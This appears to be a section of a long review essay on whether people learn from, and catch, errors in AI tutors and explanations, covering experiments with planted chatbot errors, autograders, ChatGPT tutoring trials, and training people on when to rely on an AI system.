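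Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. When the highlight was fully correct, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's decisions, while many others did little better than guess. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Partial errors mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the explanation at all.

Even people who predicted well often couldn't say how the AI worked. Of the 23 high scorers, nine described the wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to read the highlight without understanding what it marked, and others may have struggled to put a visual pattern into words. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70 per cent overlap, 40 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent did, although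 as a group they could barely predict it at either level.

A highlight that still covered 70 per cent of the right place was almost useless, while people seem to have learned about buildings from explanations that were entirely wrong. The tasks and measures differed, but the most important difference is probably what other information people had. Participants in both experiments saw right answers during practice. Those studying buildings also had a description of the style and could look for its features in the photograph themselves. In the graph experiment, participants could learn from a right answer that a peak or valley mattered, but not which one, so they depended on the highlight. Whether people can learn despite a wrong explanation, including one from a mathematics tutor with planted errors, may depend largely on whether they have another way to find out what is true.

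## Mathematics and statistics tutors with planted errors

Mathematics teachers sometimes give students wrong explanations on purpose. An erroneous worked example is a problem with a step-by-step solution that contains a mistake in one step, which the student has to find and correct. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested the idea in *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (2007) with students learning to solve probability problems. Some saw only correct solutions, and others saw a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Students who already knew a fair amount did better on unfamiliar problems after seeing the mixture. Those who knew little did better with correct solutions only, and they learned more from the incorrect ones if the researchers had marked the mistake.

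An insurer could use its AI system's worst rationales in this way, by giving trainees an old claim and asking what is wrong with the reason the system gave. But nothing marks an AI tutor's accidental mistakes as mistakes, as when GUIDON dismissed a patient's age as evidence. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, accepts that one could argue such mistakes are productive, because a student who catches one learns to think critically. The assistant's developers still regard most false feedback as undesirable and try to minimise it.

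The argument depends on how well students catch mistakes when they don't know which statements are wrong. Two experiments published in 2025 seem to have opposite results on this.

### Feedback that was wrong every time

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked through twelve mathematics problems on three topics. Three groups got feedback from a language model, which was always accurate for one group, wrong half the time for another and wrong every time for the third. The fourth group got no feedback. The errors were hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as true. Learners answered the same questions before and after the lesson, and the researchers measured learning as the rise in their scores.

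Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always accurate or always wrong, and both groups gained significantly more than the group without feedback. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people whose feedback was always wrong noticed the errors and so thought harder about the problems. Learners did rate the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. Those who got only errors also took longer than those without feedback, and were more confused. But if noticing errors helped, the learners who were best at it should have gained the most. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, yet prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much people gained. Perhaps the better-informed learners had less room to improve. Even if noticing errors did help,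 learners might have gained more by spending the extra time on a correct explanation.

The smaller gain in the group whose feedback was half wrong could easily be chance. The groups had only about 63 people each, and a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't establish that the two groups differ. The experiment's extended abstract mentions no such difference. It would be strange if half-wrong feedback were worse than entirely wrong feedback, but one possible reason is that learners who find a mistake in every text soon stop trusting any of them, while those who find half of them correct have to judge each one.

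The extended abstract also gives two incompatible results for how useful learners found the feedback. In the first, learners who got only errors rated it more useful than the other two groups did. In the second, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The second is more believable, because people are unlikely to find feedback more useful while finding it less accurate. It also fits the researchers' conclusion that learners' impressions are a poor guide to how much they have learned.

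### A chatbot with false facts about statistics

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, found that chatbot errors did a lot of harm. They built an online introductory statistics course with a chatbot that learners could question at any time, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about course topics. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, also had an online textbook and could use search engines. Each chatbot response had a button below it for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

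On average, participants had about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Tiffany Li's university. Participants who encountered errors got between 25 and 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those whose chatbot made no errors. Some people may have noticed errors without reporting them, so the share of errors noticed could be higher than 15 per cent. But the lower accuracy suggests that most people didn't notice the errors, or noticed them too late.

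The researchers interviewed participants about how they decided what to check. Some compared the chatbot's response with what they already knew, and looked no further if they saw no conflict. This works for someone who knows statistics, but beginners know too little to notice many errors this way. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. People who trusted it less were more likely to report its errors.

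People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English reported fewer of the errors. Accuracy on the practice problems fell most among women and among people who knew less about statistics beforehand. Li suggests that instructors wait to introduce such chatbots until students know the basics of a concept and are preparing for a test.

### Why the results differ

| | Steinbach and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
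|---|---|---|
| Form of help | Feedback on twelve mathematics problems | Chatbot that answered questions about statistics |
| Errors | In none, half or all of the feedback | Particular false facts about each topic |
| Whether learners noticed | Rated the feedback as less accurate when it had more errors | Reported about 15% of errors |
| Main measure | Gain from pre-test to post-test | Accuracy on practice problems with the chatbot available |
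| Comparison | Learners without feedback | Learners whose chatbot made no errors |
| Result of constant or planted errors | More learning than without feedback | 25–30% correct instead of 60–66% |

Steinbach and colleagues compared wrong feedback with no feedback, whereas Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't. Li and colleagues had no group that studied statistics from the textbook alone, so we can't tell from their results whether an unreliable chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

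The measures also differ. Accuracy on practice problems is a form of assisted accuracy, since participants could ask the chatbot about the problem they were solving and copy its false answer. A low score could mean that they had learned something false, or only that they had copied a false answer. Li and colleagues do conclude that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and people's confidence in their own ability. But their study was a quasi-experiment, in which they used a statistical model instead of full random assignment to separate the effect of the errors from other influences.

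Differences in what the studies compared and measured can't explain why one set of learners noticed the errors and the other mostly didn't. The most likely reason is that errors in mathematical feedback are easier to see. If a hint gives x = 6 as the solution to 3x + 5 = 20, the learner can put 6 back into the equation and get 23. A beginner can't check a false statement about what a p-value means by calculating, so they have to look it up, and they have no particular reason to. Feedback that is wrong every time is also easier to recognise than an occasional falsehood in an otherwise accurate conversation.

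Unusual mistakes may help for a similar reason. Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* reports an advantage for children who worked with a robot that made atypical mistakes. Children who did more teaching also learned more, but this didn't explain the advantage. Perhaps the atypical mistakes were easier to notice.

Participants in the statistics course could consult the textbook throughout, whereas people in the graph experiment had no source except a misplaced highlight. Both groups did badly, so access to another source is evidently not enough if people have no reason to suspect that they need it.

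### Wrong marks beside right answers

An earlier experiment with computer science students shows that displaying correct answers can help very little. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues studied a program that marks short written answers in an introductory university course. Students described in plain English what a few lines of Python code did, and the program marked each description right or wrong. Below the mark, it always displayed model answers and a labelled diagram of the code. The students then did a second series of slightly altered problems, so that the researchers could estimate how marking errors in the first series had affected learning.

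Students learned less when the program marked a wrong answer as right, largely because they didn't realise it had made a mistake. They could have found the mistake by comparing two sentences on the same screen, but many skimmed or skipped the model answers once they had been told they were right. Others seemed reluctant to admit that their answer was wrong after the program had accepted it.

The reverse mistake, marking a right answer as wrong, did less consistent harm. It lowered later scores among students who took part through a survey, but not among those who explained their thinking to an interviewer as they worked. The researchers think that giving these explanations protected the interviewed students. When the mistake did cause harm, it was often because students reworded a good answer until it was too vague to count as correct.

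Students who were doing better in the course were less likely to notice that the program had wrongly accepted an answer, and their later scores fell further. They may have been more confident in their wrong answers. In the two experiments with tutors, by contrast, knowing more either helped people recognise errors or limited the damage. The difference may be that knowledge helps people challenge statements that conflict with what they believe, while a mark that accepts their own wrong answer agrees with what they believe.

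This is a risk for an overseer who decides before looking at the AI's output. Suppose an insurance reviewer wrongly judges a claim to be honest, and the system gives the same verdict. She then has less reason to read the system's explanation, so she could miss her mistake even if the explanation would reveal it.

Li and colleagues cite older research in which people who had failed to learn a simple task from inaccurate feedback didn't start learning immediately when the feedback became accurate. If the same holds for AI tutors, correcting a tutor won't immediately undo the harm to people who have already used it.

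### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

One response to these results is to make the chatbot sound less certain. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two modified versions of a chatbot in a science and mathematics course, one that always expressed uncertainty and one that gave shorter responses.

People who used the uncertain chatbot adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. We would expect this when every response carries a warning. If a chatbot sounds unsure in all its responses and 20 per cent of them are wrong, its tone doesn't help the learner tell which ones to check. The learner becomes more cautious in general and may ignore good explanations along with bad ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who stop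 using the chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the material.

The shorter responses helped people detect errors in logic, perhaps because a gap in an argument is easier to see in a shorter text. But they didn't lead people to consult other resources more often. Someone who suspects that a fact is false has to look it up, so brevity can't help much with factual errors, the kind that caused the harm in the first experiment.

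A rough calculation suggests that catching somewhat more errors would have achieved little there. If participants who caught an error did as well as those with an accurate chatbot, they scored about 63 per cent. With a detection rate of 15 per cent, the others must then have scored about 21 per cent to produce an average of 27.5, since 0.15 × 63 + 0.85 × 21 ≈ 27.5. Doubling the detection rate would raise the average only to about 34 per cent, and this estimate may be too optimistic because people who catch errors probably know more to begin with. Removing the errors before learners see them would be much more effective.

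### Removing errors before the lesson

In an early experiment, reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) had the December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5 write hints for textbook problems in algebra and statistics. Each hint was a complete worked solution. Six undergraduates checked by hand whether each solution reached the right answer by correct steps, and 32 per cent of the hints failed.

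The researchers also tried a technique called self-consistency. They asked ChatGPT each question ten times, grouped the responses by their final answer and took the most common one, choosing at random if there was a tie. This removed almost all the errors in algebra, and more than half of those in statistics:

| Subject | Wrong on first asking | Wrong after taking the most common of ten answers |
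|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

The method works if the model's mistakes vary. Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time and makes a different mistake each other time. The right answer will be the most common one if it appears at least twice in ten attempts, which happens about 99 per cent of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right answer otherwise, the wrong answer will be the most common about 73 per cent of the time, so the method makes an error more likely. Errors in statistics may have survived more often because ChatGPT repeated them. Repeated errors are also the most likely to teach a learner a false rule.

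The learners saw no faulty hints, because Bhandari had checked every hint before the experiment and removed any problem whose hint contained an error. The experiment therefore measures how well people learn from checked hints. It is not evidence that people can learn from a tutor that is wrong a third of the time. The learners also saw ChatGPT's original responses, not answers chosen by self-consistency.

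The 274 participants were online workers who each studied one of the four subjects. After a three-question pre-test, they worked on five problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints, and then took the same test again. Scores rose by 17.0 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 with the human tutors' hints and 1.9 without hints. The gain from ChatGPT's hints was significantly larger than the gain without hints, but not significantly different from the gain with the tutors' hints. The ChatGPT group averaged 44 per cent on the pre-test, compared with 55 per cent for the group without hints, so it had more room to improve. Pardos and Bhandari found no significant difference in pre-test scores within any single subject, though the groups for each subject were small.

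Everyone in this experiment, including people without hints, saw whether their answers were right and could ask for the correct answer. Pardos and Bhandari also worked on Steinbach's experiment. If its tutoring system marked answers the same way, learners given entirely wrong feedback would have had a reliable check on it, which would help to explain how they learned anything.

One person checked all the hints in 47 minutes, or about 38 seconds each, and the time needed doesn't grow with the number of learners. This gives teaching an advantage over justifying single decisions, where somebody has to check each new rationale. But the advantage applies only to lessons that people prepare in advance. If a chatbot writes a fresh explanation for each student, nobody has read it beforehand, and the student is in much the same position as an overseer reading an explanation of a single decision.

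Textbook problems are also unusually easy to check, because their answers are known. To check the statement that "fraud is more common in the first month of a policy", an insurer needs reliable outcomes for many old claims, so the check would take much longer than 38 seconds.

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school algebra than ChatGPT did in 2022, so its error rates from that year don't apply to them. But a model that is given the correct answers can still write incorrect explanations, for example by misdescribing what a student did wrong. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), GPT-4 had the correct answers to a mock statistics exam, but 7 per cent of the 2,389 feedback texts it wrote contained errors.

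### Whether the explanation does the teaching

People in the buildings experiment may have learned mainly from right answers, but educational research has generally found that explanations matter to learning. Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Feedback*, report the discussions of 50 researchers who met in Germany in 2025. They note that, in meta-analyses, explanations, hints and worked examples produce more learning than telling students only whether they were right or what the correct answer was. Some of the researchers warned against treating this as settled, because many of the underlying studies may have been too small and the meta-analyses could be biased.

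In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested the point with a current language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 400 adults who took part had just failed to write an equation for a fence with one side missing. They then practised on three related problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

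After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of help:

- The correct equation, and nothing more.
- The correct equation with a general explanation and a diagram.
- The same explanation and diagram, with two or three sentences from the model about the person's own mistake.
- A conversation in which the model withheld the equation and asked questions that led towards it.

In these conversations, the tutor broke a problem into smaller ones. One participant left out a whole side because of the gate and began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, then whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant found the right equation. If someone was still stuck after six replies, the tutor gave the answer and explained it. Participants reached the correct answer through these conversations after 131 of their 206 errors.

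People who had these conversations scored nine percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on harder versions of the practice problems than people who had read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so they can't have designed the experiment to produce one. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = .048), and the conversations gave no advantage on the other two kinds of test question, one of which repeated the missing-side problem while the other combined several features. The conversations also took 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven for the explanations, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra practice time.

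On all three measures, there was no significant difference between people who saw only the correct equation and everyone who got some kind of explanation, including those in the conversations. Adding comments on a person's own mistake to the general explanation made no detectable difference. Even so, people who got explanations thought they had learned more and found the feedback more helpful.

All the participants were beginners, and Asher and colleagues think beginners may be unable to follow an explanation of the principle but can compare their own equation with the right one. More knowledgeable learners might benefit more from such an explanation. The null result also applies only to problems with a short correct answer. Seeing the correct "2x + 2y − 10" next to their own "x + 2y" nearly shows learners what they did wrong, but seeing "fraudulent" next to their own "honest" does not.

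Wrong explanations could do substantial harm even if correct ones add little, although the buildings experiment would also be consistent with little harm. A correct explanation may be redundant because it agrees with what the learner has already worked out from the answer, whereas a wrong one forces the learner to decide which to believe.

Guided questions may be even more sensitive to errors. The tutor in this experiment had the correct equation and a correct explanation to work from. With a wrong equation, it would have led people to reason their own way towards a false conclusion. They might also have learned that conclusion better, because people in the nutrition experiments learned more from reasons they had to use. Nobody has shown how often learners would notice the error.

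The tutor also started the conversation after every attempt, which matters because students often don't use optional help. Asher and colleagues compare this with a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that students in 18 middle schools could turn to during mathematics practice. Students used it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and their test scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

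### A thousand students in Turkey

The high-school experiment mentioned earlier, in which an unrestricted chatbot left students worse at mathematics, took place in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part, according to The Hechinger Report, which described a draft of the paper. In each of four 90-minute sessions, teachers first reviewed a topic the class had already covered. The students then practised with ChatGPT, with a version of it that acted as a tutor, or without technology, and afterwards took a test on their own.

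| | Correct practice problems, compared with no technology | Score on the later test, compared with no technology |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative differences. If students without technology averaged 60 on the test, a score 17 per cent lower would be about 50.

Ordinary ChatGPT was a poor source of explanations. It answered only half of the practice problems correctly. Its arithmetic was wrong 8 per cent of the time, and its method was wrong 42 per cent of the time. Most students who tried to learn from it would have had difficulty telling when the method was wrong.

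Bastani and colleagues put more weight on another cause. Students often just asked for the answer, so they missed the practice of solving the problem themselves. On this view, even a chatbot that made no errors would have done harm. The trial can't separate the two causes, because ordinary ChatGPT both gave away answers and made errors, while the tutor version gave hints instead of answers and worked from correct solutions the researchers supplied. Separating them would take two more groups, one with a chatbot that gives away correct answers and one with a tutor that gives faulty hints.

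Students who used ordinary ChatGPT didn't think they had learned less. Those who used the tutor version thought they had done significantly better on the test, but they hadn't. These results suggest that we can't rely on learners to notice a harmful tutor and stop using it.

Later research found that unrestricted help doesn't always harm learning. Steindl, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Prompt-Moderated LLMs for Math Tutoring*, gave university students either an ordinary language model or one with instructions that restricted how it helped. When the students then worked without the models, both groups did better than a control group. University students may be more willing than schoolchildren to work through an answer they could copy.

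Giving an AI tutor correct solutions does not guarantee learning either. The Turkish tutor worked from correct solutions, yet its students learned no more than those who practised alone. Physics students at Harvard used a tutor that also worked from correct solutions, and they learned considerably more from it than from a class on the same topic, according to another article in The Hechinger Report. Gregory Kestin, who developed the Harvard tutor, credits its teaching methods, including an instruction to write no more than a few sentences at a time. His is only one of several possible explanations, because the two trials also differed in their subject, their students and what they compared the tutor with.

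## Teaching people where an AI model fails before they work with it

The mathematics tutors taught a subject to students who weren't expected to supervise an AI system afterwards. An overseer needs to know both the subject and where the system goes wrong. An insurer could teach a reviewer about insurance and the system before her first live claim.

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, built lessons from 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, in which the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake. A simple model that adds up a weight for each word classified 86 per cent of unseen reviews correctly. People are bad at this task, so the researchers hoped to teach them some of the model's patterns.

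### Ten reviews with the important words in colour

In most versions of the tutorial, participants studied ten reviews. They judged each one themselves, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the review with its ten most important words in colour. Red words counted towards a fake and green words towards a genuine review. The researchers compared three ways of picking the reviews:

- Random choice.
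- SP-LIME, an existing method that picks reviews which between them contain as many important words as possible. Each word j has an importance I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), where W_ij is its weight in review i, or zero if it isn't highlighted there. A set of reviews scores the sum of I_j over every word highlighted in at least one of them.
- Spaced repetition, a new variant. A word adds to the score only if it is highlighted in two reviews at least three places apart in the lesson, because people remember things better when they meet them again after a gap.

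A fourth group read guidelines from published papers instead. One guideline was that fake reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine reviews are more specific about the room and the location. A fifth group got the guidelines and the spaced-repetition examples, and a sixth had no tutorial. Each group had 80 people, who then judged 20 new reviews without help.

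Every group with a tutorial did better than the group without one, but accuracy reached only about 60 per cent. The improvement was statistically significant for the guidelines and for the random examples. No tutorial was significantly better than another, so selecting reviews carefully did not detectably improve accuracy over picking them at random. However, 90 per cent of participants who got both guidelines and selected examples found the tutorial useful, significantly more than among those who got random examples.

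In a second experiment, 480 new people took the combined tutorial and then got different amounts of help while judging. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60 to about 70 per cent. Highlights in a single colour, which don't show which answer a word favours, made no significant difference, and neither did adding the model's answer to the red and green ones. A third experiment, also with 480 people, gave everyone highlights during the test but a tutorial to only half, and the tutorial still improved accuracy. Highlights from the simple model also worked better than those from BERT, a neural network, even though BERT was more accurate (91 per cent).

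Even with a tutorial and live help, most people did worse than the simple model alone. Interviews with 16 students suggest one reason. All 12 who had studied selected examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake review, and made up reasons to help them remember. Seven just memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Another invented a rule about the length of reviews. Clancey had found that MYCIN's rules also lacked the reasons behind them.

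The experiment couldn't show that it's wrong to treat "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, because the test reviews were about the same 20 hotels. The tutorials also never showed the model making a mistake, since it had classified all ten reviews in each one correctly.

### Choosing examples that show when to rely on an AI

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, set out to teach people when to use an AI's answer and when to work alone. They began with a mathematical model of the learner, based on research suggesting that people decide by recalling similar cases:

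1. The learner starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure.
2. Each teaching example comes with a lesson, either "use the AI" or "answer it yourself". The lesson covers every case that is similar enough to the example.
3. For a new case, the learner finds the examples that cover it and adds up their similarities separately for each lesson. They follow the lesson with the larger total. If no example covers the case, they fall back on habit.

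Suppose a question about roses has a similarity of 0.9 to a taught question about flowering plants that the AI got wrong, and a similarity of 0.6 to a geography question that the AI got right. The learner therefore answers the rose question alone.

A program then chooses the examples by testing them on this simulated learner. It needs an estimate of whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right on each past case. It tests every available example with every possible size of region around it, keeps the example and region size that together remove the most errors, and repeats this until the lesson is long enough.

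Such a step-by-step search can miss the best set, but the researchers proved a limit on how much worse its result can be if all the cases in a region call for the same decision. The limit is L(chosen set) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best set) + (1/e) × L(no lesson), where L is the learner's total error and 1/e is about 0.37. If the simulated learner makes 40 errors without a lesson and 10 with the best one, it makes at most 21 with the chosen lesson. Real people may not learn like the simulated learner, so the proof does not cover them.

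For each teaching example, the person answers first, then learns whether they and the AI were right. Next they see words typical of the region and two more examples that mark its edge, one where the same lesson applies and one where the opposite lesson does. Finally, they write a rule in their own words, which stays on the screen during the test.

### People who wrote down the right rule

The researchers tried this on 150 online workers, who answered questions by combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI divided the questions into 11 topics, and was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 studied nine examples chosen by the new method. Another group studied examples chosen by SP-LIME, with highlighted words but no contrasting examples. Both groups then answered 15 questions, and could press a button to let the AI answer without seeing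 its answer first. A third group had no lesson but could see the AI's answers, which gave it an advantage. Scores are out of 100, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| | People | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson, AI's answers visible | 50 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| SP-LIME lesson | 50 | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
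| New method, everyone | 50 | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| New method, right rules | 25 | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| New method, wrong or unclear rules | 25 | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Of the 50 people taught by the new method, 25 wrote down the right rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the SP-LIME group. Among the other 25 taught by the new method, 11 wrote rules that made no sense. The remaining 14 wrote about the type of question or made their rules too broad or too narrow, for example by concluding that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians.

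People who wrote the right rules scored nine points higher overall than those who didn't, a significant difference. But nobody was assigned to learn the right rules, so the difference may arise because careful readers are better at both working out rules and answering the questions.

The scores in the last column are a stronger reason for doubt. Because the AI was always right or always wrong on a topic, people who followed correct rules should have scored close to 100 on the questions they left to it. They scored 53, and leaving every question to the AI would have earned 47, so they were barely better than chance at choosing which questions to give it. Mozannar and colleagues noticed that people often didn't follow their own rules. This may be because pressing the button took less effort than finding an answer in the passage.

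### Lessons that a language model puts into words

Half the learners had drawn the wrong lesson, so the next version of the method stated the rule in words. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI. A program then placed the cases in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together, and searched for regions where people would make fewer mistakes if they changed their habit of using or ignoring the AI. Each region had to be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases had to call for the same choice between the two.

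A language model then described each region, starting with 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside. The program looked for an outside example that fitted the description closely and an inside example that fitted it poorly. The language model used these to revise the description, and the cycle repeated. For a region of empty roads, the first description was of highways at night in various kinds of weather. The program then found a picture of a busy city street at night that was outside the region, and the final description specified that the highway was uncongested.

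In the main test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. Each lesson covered one region. People judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the region's description and advice. At the end, they repeated any lesson whose example they had got wrong. In the second test, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model that gave a one-sentence reason with each answer. Each condition had about 50 participants.

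| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI and live advice on when to use it, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8. The lessons made no difference on exam questions.

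It is less clear that the descriptions helped. Another group practised with feedback but no descriptions, on examples from regions that a different method had found, and scored 80.4 per cent. That is 2.2 points less than the group with full lessons, a gap hardly larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points. Much of the benefit may have come from practising with feedback.

For the exam questions, the researchers point to the large gap between people and the AI, and to GPT-3.5's reasons, which sometimes included statements that it couldn't answer. The gap matters because knowing that an AI is unreliable helps only if you have a better option than accepting its answer. If people would get 53 per cent right in every subject on their own, they would gain by overruling the AI only in subjects where it was right less often than that. In a subject where it was right 60 per cent of the time,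 a correct warning that it often fails there would lower their scores if they responded by answering alone.

Everyone in these experiments, including people who had no lessons, saw a summary card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on some kinds of case, so the comparison measures what detailed lessons add to the card. The card alone might help staff who have had no training.

### Lessons about a language model's errors

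Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons about GPT-3.5 had failed. They first asked whether the model's errors formed patterns worth teaching, using two measures for any group of questions:

- Coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors.
- Error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group.

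A lesson about a group is seldom useful if the group has low coverage, and it mostly warns people against correct answers if the group has a low error ratio. The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three of the group's questions wrong.

Such groups did exist in a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill. GPT-3.5 had five, which together covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which covered 11.2 per cent. Someone who learned to recognise that group perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors on these problems. Current models make even fewer mistakes, so lessons about them may have to cover kinds of question that they usually get right. Such a lesson would have to be a reason to check answers rather than reject them, since most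 of the rejected answers would be right.

The automatic descriptions of the errors were also weak. The researchers had a language model rate how well each description matched a known pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings for the method from the traffic light study never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something essential and could mislead. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, with averages close to 4 in many cases.

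Stringham and colleagues also measured success differently. People may recognise that the AI will get a question wrong without knowing the answer themselves, so an overall accuracy score can't show whether they recognised it. Instead, 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, read 20 exam questions and recorded whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each one. They then studied the descriptions from the earlier experiment and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the model's failures (p = .0009).

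This is encouraging, but the experiment had no control group. Some people might have improved just by thinking about the same questions twice. The effect also varied greatly by subject:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| General facts about the world | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
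| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions explicitly mentioned most of the subjects in which people improved. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description that didn't clearly fit the question. People in the Wikipedia experiment wrote down the wrong rule, whereas here they were given the rule and misjudged which cases it covered. A reviewer who learns that a system is weak on "documents from abroad" could similarly apply this to every claim with a foreign name on it.

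The participants decided whether to use the model before seeing any answer, whereas a reviewer has an answer to accept or reject. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taught reviewers a language model's typical errors and then measured how many wrong outputs they caught. The 2023 exam-question experiment came close, since people saw GPT-3.5's answers after their lessons, but it reported overall accuracy instead. A medical trial by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, which *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites, concerns automation bias among doctors trained in AI literacy, which is general knowledge about AI rather than knowledge of where a particular model fails. Researchers have done much more work on help given during judging, such as critiques of a model's answer.

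### Letting operators see the automation fail

People can also learn from experience. Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and a colleague published an experiment in 2008 in which 24 people ran a process control simulation. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. Because participants could look up the data behind each diagnosis, the researchers could measure how much of the necessary checking participants did.

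People generally checked the aid's diagnoses too little. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked significantly more, though not necessarily enough. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least. But some people who checked too little still avoided the mistake, so more checking doesn't always mean fewer errors.

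This kind of lesson can be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had another 24 people use a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and followed false ones just as often.

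They had learned that the alarm could fail, but apparently not that the whole system could. This may be reasonable, since one part of a machine can be faulty while another works well. Similarly, showing an insurer's trainees fraudulent claims that the system missed may not make them more sceptical of its flags. The training would also have to include legitimate claims that the system wrongly flagged.

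Experience seems to work better than a general warning, since the comparison group had been warned and still overlooked more faults. More recent evidence suggests that explaining specific weaknesses can also work. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that such explanations improved performance in work where operators have to respond to a changing situation.

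An influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. They show that training can reduce particular errors, but with only 24 people each, they are too small to establish by how much.

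### When an update changes where the model fails

A lesson about a model can become false when its developer updates the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If she still trusts it on those patients, her decisions may get worse even though the system is more accurate overall.

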